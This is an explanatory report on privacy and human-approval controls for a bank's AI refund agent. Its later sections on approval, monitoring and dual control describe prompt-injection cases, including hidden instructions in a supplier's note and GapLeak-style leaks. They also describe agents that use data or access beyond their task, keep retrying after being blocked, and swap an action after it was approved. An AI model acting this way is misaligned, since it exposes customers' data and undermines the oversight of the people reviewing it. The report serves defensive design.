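The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonymisation makes data harder to connect to a person but does not aim to cut the link completely. Replacing names with tokens from a vault is pseudonymisation, and the messages are still personal data for the bank because it holds the vault.

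It is harder to say whether pseudonymised data are personal data for the company that hosts the model. The leading case arose from the 2017 failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The commenters complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared.

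The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone. If a recipient can't identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, which received their comments, because that duty depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the comments. The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but regulators also apply its reasoning to the GDPR.

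Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), tokenised messages that a bank sends to its model provider would usually still be personal data for the provider. The guidelines state that a company that processes data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the other's perspective. In their example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both because the retailer can identify the customers. A model provider that handles prompts only on the bank's instructions is in the same position as the agency, so it still has the GDPR duties of a company that processes data on another's behalf.

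Under the guidelines, a firm can safely treat data as fully anonymous if no one could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. If any of these is possible, the data needs further analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are a draft, and the consultation closed on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. An earlier compromise text would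 treat pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by late October, so a bank can't rely on the new wording yet.

### Identification from context

Redaction software may miss details that identify a person without a name or number. For example, a customer might write, "I'm the only vet on the island, and the hotel charged me again on the night of my father's funeral." Anyone who knows the island can tell who wrote this. In a simpler example from the EDPB, many people on a busy street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person may be doing both.

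Language models make it easier to use such clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models Reddit posts and asked them to infer attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and anonymising the posts with a standard tool did not reliably prevent this. A few correct guesses can be enough to identify someone, even if knowing their city alone is not. Current models are much stronger than those in the study.

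Firms can rarely remove every identifying clue, because the clues may be the reason for the request. The funeral, for example, explains why the customer could not have stayed at the hotel that night. Under EU law, identifiability also changes with technology, so the EDPB recommends that firms periodically reassess data they once considered anonymous.

### Data that comes back through tools and logs

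The harness has to redact every tool result as well as the customer's messages, because an account lookup can return the customer's name, address and date of birth. Transaction lists can also reveal information about a customer's health, for example through payments to a cancer clinic. A type-based detector would not usually mark the clinic's name as personal data.

Customers also upload photographs of receipts and bank statements. Presidio has a separate module that reads the text in an image and covers the personal details it finds. A developer who connects only the text module leaves the photographs unredacted.

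Logs can collect personal data from places nobody thought to redact. The policy engine's log contains the arguments of each tool call, and an error message may quote the text that caused the error. Burkin's detectors return only the position and category of each finding, so they don't add to this problem. The bank can replace the customer's account number in the log with a token, which an auditor can look up in the vault to match the entry to the payment ledger.

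Redaction software will miss some identifiers, so the bank needs other controls as well. For example, if the bank labels all text from a customer's file as sensitive, a flow rule can block an upload even when the software has missed a name in the text.

### Tasks that need the real value

The payment system needs the real card number to issue a refund and can't use a token such as CARD-7F3A. With a vault, the model produces a refund call containing the token, and the enforcement point replaces the token with the real number once the policy engine has allowed the call. This gives the refund tool the number without ever passing it to the model.

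The software should use the same token for the same card throughout a conversation so that the agent can tell when two hotel charges went to one card. But if the token never changes, anyone who reads the logs over several months can follow everything that customer has done.

Access to the vault also needs narrow permissions. If the enforcement point replaced tokens in every tool call, an agent could put a card token in an email to the hotel and the software would send the real number. The bank should release card numbers only to the tools that need them.

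Tokens don't help when the model has to reason about the value itself. The name on the hotel's receipt might be "Jon Smyth" when the bank's customer is John Smith, and the agent can't tell from two tokens whether they refer to the same person. The bank could build a tool that compares the names and returns only yes or no. For less predictable questions, the bank has to either let the model read the names or pass the case to an employee.

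### Agents that use more data than they need

An agent may disclose personal data that it has a legitimate reason to hold. The *AgentDAM* benchmark tests for this by giving agents realistic tasks on simulated websites. An agent fails if it uses sensitive information that the task doesn't require. Zharmagambetov (2025) tested agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude models and found them prone to using sensitive information unnecessarily. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced the leaks. The benchmark also gave a more realistic picture than asking models questions about privacy, so a bank can't rely on an agent's good answers about confidentiality to predict its behavior.

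Later work suggests that such instructions are a weak defence when a website is designed to obtain the data. *GapLeak* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent lacks information it needs for a task and turns to more sensitive sources that it can access but is not authorised to use. Misleading guidance on the website then leads it to disclose what it has collected. Telling the agent to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the disclosures, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

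*GapLeak* distinguishes between the data an agent is allowed to use and the data it can reach. Redaction and narrow permissions reduce what the agent can reach, whereas an instruction changes only what it is allowed to use. If the refund agent needs a booking reference that the customer forgot to include, it may search her whole file for it. To keep her mortgage application out of that search, the bank has to redact it or block the agent's access to it.

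## Approval by one person

Policies and permissions can't settle every request. When the customer asks for her $740, the policy engine can confirm that the ledger contains two matching hotel charges, but the bank wants an employee to review the request before it refunds that much money. The harness has to hold the request, perhaps for hours, and give the employee enough information to judge it. It then has to make sure the refund it issues is the one the employee approved.

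### What triggers a pause

To pick out the risky requests, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining fixed properties of a request, such as the kind of action, with signals from the moment, such as the time of day or a burst of similar requests. A bank might use four triggers:

| Trigger | A request that would pause | Where the software finds the fact |
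|---|---|---|
| amount | a refund of $740 | the tool call |
| irreversibility | permanent deletion of a customer's records | a list of operations that nobody can undo |
| novelty | a refund to an account the bank has never paid | the payment ledger |
| sensitivity | an email to an outside address with a mortgage file attached | the file's label |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to arrange permission rules. The software first blocks whatever a deny rule covers, then runs whatever an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. A person therefore checks actions that nobody anticipated, but every gap in the rules makes the review queue longer.

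AWS's suggested baseline is stricter than the bank's rule because it would require approval even for a $40 refund. The agent may read data freely, but a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need a stricter check, which could be one reviewer, several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel.

AWS also warns against relying on a model to rate a request's risk if the model has read the same untrusted text as the agent. A customer's message could lead the model to rate a refund as routine. The decision should be based on fixed rules, with a model's rating as an optional addition. The FSB draft lists a low confidence score as one reason to bring in a person. This trigger has a similar weakness if the agent produces the score itself.

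### How the agent waits

One of AWS's methods uses Step Functions, its service for running processes with many steps. The $740 refund could go like this:

1. The rules determine that the refund needs approval. The software saves the proposed call, the data behind it, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences.
2. Step Functions creates a task token, a string that identifies this paused process, and stops the process there.
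3. An approval application receives the token and notifies an employee, who logs in and reads the saved material.
4. The employee approves or rejects the refund. The application sends the answer back with the token.
5. The process resumes. The harness either runs the refund or returns a refusal to the model.
6. The software logs the request, the employee's name, the decision, and the times of the notification and the answer.

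If nobody answers in time, the process can notify other reviewers, pass the request to a manager or default to a safe outcome, which AWS says is typically blocking the action. Blocking protects the bank's money, but a customer who writes on Friday evening may wait until Monday for money she is owed.

AWS's Bedrock Agents service has a simpler option, which pauses the agent and returns the operation's name and arguments to the application. The application then asks the user to approve the operation, yes or no. This suits an assistant that works for the person using it. It would not protect against improper payments by the refund agent, because the customer would be approving a payment to herself.

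### Tying the approval to one action

A task token identifies the paused process but doesn't lock the payment details. If the model had to produce the call again after approval, the new call could have a different amount or account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one a person approved. The paper recommends showing the approver the actual tool, file and recipient from trusted software's records, rather than the agent's description of them. If the arguments change after the review, the software should check the request again.

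For the refund, the enforcement point can save the call and run that saved copy once. A different amount, a different account or a second attempt would then need its own approval.

An action's arguments don't always fully specify it. If an employee approves sending `report.csv`, the agent could still rewrite the file before the email goes out, so the software has to keep the version that the employee reviewed. Facts can also change while a request waits. The hotel might reverse the charge, so the policy engine should check the ledger again just before the bank pays.

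An employee who has approved thirty nearly identical refunds will want to approve the next thirty in advance. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each is limited to a specific command, argument pattern or resource and the firm can audit and revoke it. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or require regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against approving all future operations of one type, because that removes human oversight from all of them.

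### What the approver sees

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file's name doesn't suggest a problem.

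The researchers tested how much the approval screen matters by dividing 80 volunteers among four versions of it. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
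| the arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

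Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had good reason to be suspicious because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas a bank employee would see far fewer.

People who approve a programming agent's actions often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both.

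### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose the bank's agents send 5,000 requests a day for approval. At ten seconds each, the reviews take almost 14 hours. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the reviewers are looking for five harmful requests among 4,995 legitimate ones.

People in the experiment also took longer than ten seconds. The median with the best screen was 33.2 seconds, and at that rate the same queue would take about 46 hours of work a day, which would occupy roughly six full-time employees with no breaks.

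The volunteers with the best screen also mistakenly rejected 17 of 120 legitimate requests. At that rate, the bank would turn away about 700 legitimate requests a day to stop about four harmful ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse far fewer requests, because they would soon learn that nearly every request is fine. But learning this would also make them more likely to approve the harmful ones.

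If only 200 requests a day met the bank's triggers for review, an employee could spend two minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. The bank would then depend on the triggers to catch the harmful requests, since nobody would look at the other 4,800.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many harmless prompts that they stop reading them. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can prompt its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%.

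A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. In the bank's queue, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is more suggestive of carelessness. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may just disagree with the plan, but they are evidently reading it.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned permission checks off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

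Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for a programmer who can restore yesterday's version of a file, but it works less well for a payment that has already reached another bank and is hard to reverse.

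Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it properly. Anthropic tested how well people resist it by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it caused no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment can't separate people who misjudged the command from those who never read it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruptions. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so an employee guarding the bank's money might do better, but the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain why refusals fell during a session.

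People also approve unrequested actions after reading plain-language descriptions of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually approved 40% of those seven. For example, 12 of 34 let the agent read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some may have approved deliberately because they welcomed the extra help, but the agent still gained access that its task didn't require.

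### The dispute over human review

Some regulators doubt that checking individual outputs is the right way to control AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. On this view, a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would for a process without AI.

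Firms have raised a practical version of the same doubt. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members also expected human-in-the-loop oversight to become harder to maintain. These are participants' opinions, not the Bank's policy. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards one goal, and a person who had to approve each step would save little time by using it.

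In its final guidance, by contrast, the FSB calls for risk-based triggers and, The Express Tribune reports, for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The FSB evidently still considers human approval worthwhile if firms choose well when to require it.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Accountability gives an executive a reason to build good controls, but it does not stop a $740 refund to the wrong account. An approval prompt can stop the refund, but only if the employee notices the error. The evidence on approval supports the sceptics when employees face long queues of similar requests. It is much weaker evidence about an employee who reviews a few unusual payments a day with the relevant records at hand, because none of these experiments tested that.

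A bank can also ask people to approve rules instead of individual actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank, taken from the FSB's June draft, that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its agent proposes new detection rules, and the fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. Specialists can study a proposed rule properly, which would be impossible for every signal. The system contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20%. But a mistake in an approved rule affects every transaction the rule covers.

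### Fewer prompts

If fatigue causes bad approvals, sending people fewer and riskier requests should help. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, but the simulated day suggests that fewer prompts are not enough. In one group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of those seven actions, no better than the 40% among people who answered all 18 prompts.

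Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the test provides little evidence about how reviewers perform after several hours. It does show that selecting the right requests for review doesn't ensure that people will refuse them. Participants saw the agent's proposed action but no warning that it went beyond the task.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. The bank can avoid this by writing "never" for actions it already knows it would refuse.

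Software can take over many of those refusals. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and checks each proposed action against the user's restriction. They tested it on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Unsafe actions took effect in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the monitor and in 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. The monitor also flags cases where evidence is missing. It blocked these in the test, but the researchers suggest sending them to a person with a note of what is missing. A person is more useful for these cases than for confirming ones the software can already decide.

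### Models that review routine actions

Auto mode, the model-based reviewer that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, replaces most of Claude Code's prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The review has several stages:

1. Actions that only read data, and edits inside the project's own folder, go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
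3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The limit in the last step matters because an agent may keep trying after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying another approach after several refusals. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

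The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk it into an approval, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. Anthropic measured its errors on three sets of actions:

| Review | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
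|---|---|---|---|
| quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| full review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false denials but more than doubles the missed violations. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" code is not consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

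In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their check would have raised the total only to 943. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the system with synthetic examples. After Anthropic gave the model more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

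Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and another model graded the harm.

At the full review's error rates, the bank's 5,000 requests would produce about 20 false denials and four correct ones. If an employee reviewed all 24, one in six would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand among all requests, and the employee could spend 15 minutes on each. About one harmful request a day would still go through without anyone seeing it.

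Those rates come from programming work, so the bank can't count on them. Auto mode also treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants. That makes sense when programmers give instructions about their own files, but the refund agent's messages come from customers, some of whom may be lying. A reviewing model would therefore have to check the refund against the bank's rules and records.

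Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems, and does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. A bank could similarly let a model screen small refunds and still require an employee to approve large ones.

### Checking the approvers

According to the FSB's draft, firms should look for rubber-stamping and also investigate frequent overrides, which may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. AWS recommends periodically reviewing approval records for signs of approver fatigue and adjusting what triggers an approval request in response.

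The approval rate by itself is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviews requests. If five of 5,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, barely less than someone who approves everything without reading it. The time between opening a request and answering it is more informative, since nobody can read a customer's message and compare two transactions in two seconds. But a slow answer may only mean that the reviewer stepped away.

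Anthropic's experiment suggests a more direct test, in which a bank could occasionally put a harmful request into the queue, with the payment disabled, and record whether the reviewer catches it. If each reviewer received one such request every working day, the bank would have about 20 results per person after a month, enough to identify someone who approves nearly everything.

A reviewer can get a poor result without being careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. If most of the bank's reviewers miss the planted requests, the bank should first look at the length of the queue and the information on the screen, because a replacement reviewer would face the same conditions.

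## Approval by two people

For refunds above $10,000, the bank requires dual control, a rule that an action takes effect only when two authorised people have each approved it. This prevents one careless, deceived or dishonest employee from sending the money alone. Banks, hospitals and armies relied on versions of the rule long before AI agents existed. How well it works depends on whether the second person judges the request independently, which often doesn't happen in practice.

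### Maker-checker, segregation of duties and split knowledge

Business banking customers mostly know dual control as maker-checker. As Roberts explains in *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions*, a firm lets some staff, the makers, enter payments and others, the checkers, release them. A maker can't release their own payment. The maker counts as one of the two people because entering a payment means judging that the firm owes the money.

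Segregation of duties divides a process among several people. For example, one employee adds new payees, another pays invoices, and a third checks the payments against the bank statement each month. A thief would have to control several of these steps to steal money and hide it, even though no single step needs two approvals.

Split knowledge protects secrets, such as the keys that encrypt card numbers. Two people each hold a part of the key, and neither part reveals anything about the whole. Suppose a bank's key is 1011. The bank generates a random part, 0110, for one person and gives the other 1101. To rebuild the key, they compare the parts digit by digit and write 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. To someone who holds only 0110, all sixteen possible keys are still equally likely. If the bank had instead cut the key in half and handed out 10 and 11, each person would have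 only four keys left to try.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires both split knowledge and dual control when staff handle readable encryption keys by hand. Its stated aim is that no one person knows a whole key or can carry out an operation with it alone. WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* rules out merely splitting a key into two parts. Card companies impose PCI DSS through contracts; it is not a statute. An agent that received both parts of a key would defeat the rule, so a bank should keep both parts out of its reach.

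### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act has an explicit two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification. A shop might use this technology to compare the face of everyone who walks in with a database of known thieves. Under paragraph 5 of the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the shop may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover a banking app that compares a customer's face with her own stored photograph, because one of the Act's recitals excludes one-to-one verification.

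Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are also exempt from the requirement, but only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

Recital 73, which helps to interpret the article, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically. Such a log proves only that two people clicked a button, not that each of them compared the faces.

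These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted the Commission's proposed postponement, so the two-person rule now applies from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

None of this covers refunds. The bank set the $10,000 threshold itself, and its approach is similar to the dual authorisation that the FSB suggested in its June draft.

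### A $12,000 refund

Suppose a hotel charges a small company twice for a conference, and the company asks the bank for $12,000 back.

1. The agent finds the two charges and proposes the refund. The policy engine determines that the amount needs two approvals, and the enforcement point saves the call and holds it.
2. The software picks two approvers from a list. It leaves out anyone who dealt with the company's complaint, recently changed its account details or wrote the agent's rules. Neither the agent nor the first approver gets to choose the second.
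3. The first approver logs in and checks the ledger for two matching charges. He also confirms that the money will go back to the account that paid.
4. The second approver receives the same saved call but not her colleague's answer or comments. She checks something he didn't, such as whether the hotel has already reversed the charge.
5. The enforcement point verifies that two different people approved the same call and that neither approval has expired. The policy engine checks the ledger once more, and the harness runs the saved call once.
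6. If either approver refuses, the refund stops and a supervisor receives the reason. The software must not pass the request to new approvers until two of them happen to agree.

The two approvals have to be separate in four ways:

| What to separate | What goes wrong otherwise | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| identity | one person approves twice from two accounts | count people instead of accounts |
| device | malicious software on a shared computer sends both approvals | require two devices |
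| information | both approvers believe the same wrong summary | have each consult original records |
| incentive | the second approver fears contradicting a boss, or earns a bonus for speed | pick approvers from different teams and don't reward speed |

Changes to the list of approvers need approval by two people, just as refunds do. Otherwise, one administrator could create a second approver and send any refund alone. Roberts's proposal for retail customers addresses this by also requiring the second person's approval for changes to the controls.

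Software can enforce the use of separate identities and devices fairly well, but it can't verify that two people made their decisions independently. This limitation matters most when the danger is an honest mistake.

### How often both people miss the same fault

Suppose each reviewer misses a faulty request with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Usually they aren't independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to notice and colleagues tend to share training and habits. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same requests. Then:

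P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the covariance. A variable that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of two such variables is *r* times that. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version for two reviewers with different error rates.

With *p* = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

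| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

So at a correlation of 0.5, the bank's two reviewers miss three times as many faults as the simple calculation gives, but still fewer than the 20% that one reviewer would miss.

That comparison assumes that reviewers are as careful in pairs as alone, but people may relax when they know somebody else is checking. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the known objections to double-checking. If relying on each other raised each reviewer's miss rate to 40%, then at *r* = 0.5 they would together miss 28% of faults, more than one reviewer who felt fully responsible would miss alone.

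Dual control also adds little protection when reviewing is very poor. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, 86% approved a dangerous command. Even if two such testers judged independently, both would approve it about 75% of the time. A bank therefore gains more from reducing approval fatigue and making approval screens more informative than from adding a second tired reviewer.

Requiring two approvals increases false denials, because either person can refuse. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate refunds, two independent reviewers will block almost 10% of them. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 7%, but they are also more likely to both approve a refund they should refuse.

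### What hospitals learned from double-checking medicines

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. This check resembles approving a refund in that most cases are correct, the checker is busy, and a mistake can be hard to undo.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed thirteen studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Across all the studies, nurses carried out the required check for 52% to 97% of doses.

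The largest set of direct observations comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where trained observers followed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's unusually clear written policy required the second nurse to check the drug, the dose and the calculation independently, and barred either nurse from telling the other what to expect.

Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, only 36 (1%) received an independent one. For another 92.5%, nurses did a primed check, in which one nurse told the other at least some of what to expect. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others, counting every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors, even after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards. Independent checks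 were too rare to judge whether they work, and their rarity shows that nurses may almost never do them even when policy requires it.

Double-checking was associated with fewer errors when it was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and made 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 when they checked alone. Almost all of these double-checks were primed too. Perhaps a colleague pays more attention when a nurse asks for help because she is unsure than when the request is routine. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so something else about those doses may explain the difference.

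Experiments are somewhat more favourable. In a simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who had to single-check. An older comparison cited in the oncology survey found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, though its researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. A later hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the medicine. Because the audit was retrospective, it is hard to separate the effect of double-checking from the effects of other differences.

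Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret a lack of evidence. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama's review as showing that double-checking is not effective, a stronger claim than the review's own conclusion. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The Institute's argument is stronger. Nobody has properly tested independent checks at scale, so hospitals have little reason either to abandon them for their most dangerous drugs or to require them for thousands of routine doses.

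Later work suggests that people often skip most of the steps in a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, the median participant performed one of the seven items. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item performed most often. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

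A bank's approval software could easily prime the second approver. If her screen displays "Approved by J. Patel, duplicate charge confirmed", she knows what she is supposed to find before she looks. Without extra work, the software can hide the first answer until she has given her own, whereas a colleague at the next bed on a hospital ward would simply say it aloud.

### Two mistakes at Citibank

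In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023.

One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a senior manager had given final approval. According to the trial court's judgment of February 2021, they entered the transaction in the loan software as if Citibank were repaying the entire loan, and then had to divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank. This required changing three settings, but all three people believed that changing one was enough. The software warned them that funds would leave the bank but didn't state how much, and because they expected some money to leave, the warning didn't alert them to the mistake.

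The reviewers all held the same mistaken belief about the software, so their errors on this fault were perfectly correlated. A fourth or fifth approver with that belief would have approved the payment too. The bank needed a check on the outcome, such as comparing the total about to leave with the $7.8 million due. A policy engine can easily apply that rule.

Three people had reviewed Citibank's mistaken payment. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million and won in the trial court. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, after two years of litigation, because the lenders had been on notice of the mistake.

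In April 2024 Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after it was posted. Reversing it took several hours. No money left the bank, and its parent company, Citigroup, said that its other controls would have prevented that. The amount exceeded the combined value of all S&P 500 companies, so any sensible upper limit in the software would have rejected the entry before either employee saw it.

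In the second case, a later check by a person did work. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, meaning that it processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. It had thirteen the year before. These figures don't show how often dual control fails, because payments that a second employee stops rarely make the news.

### Whether the agent can be the maker

In ordinary maker-checker, one person enters a payment and another releases it. If the bank's agent enters the $12,000 refund and one employee releases it, only one person has judged the refund, although the screen may still show a maker and a checker. The bank has replaced dual control with single approval, even though its written procedure hasn't changed.

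An agent can therefore prepare the payment as long as it doesn't count towards the two approvals. This requires one more person than the bank's old process, and some banks will be tempted to leave that person out. If they do, they should at least record that the refund had only one human approver.

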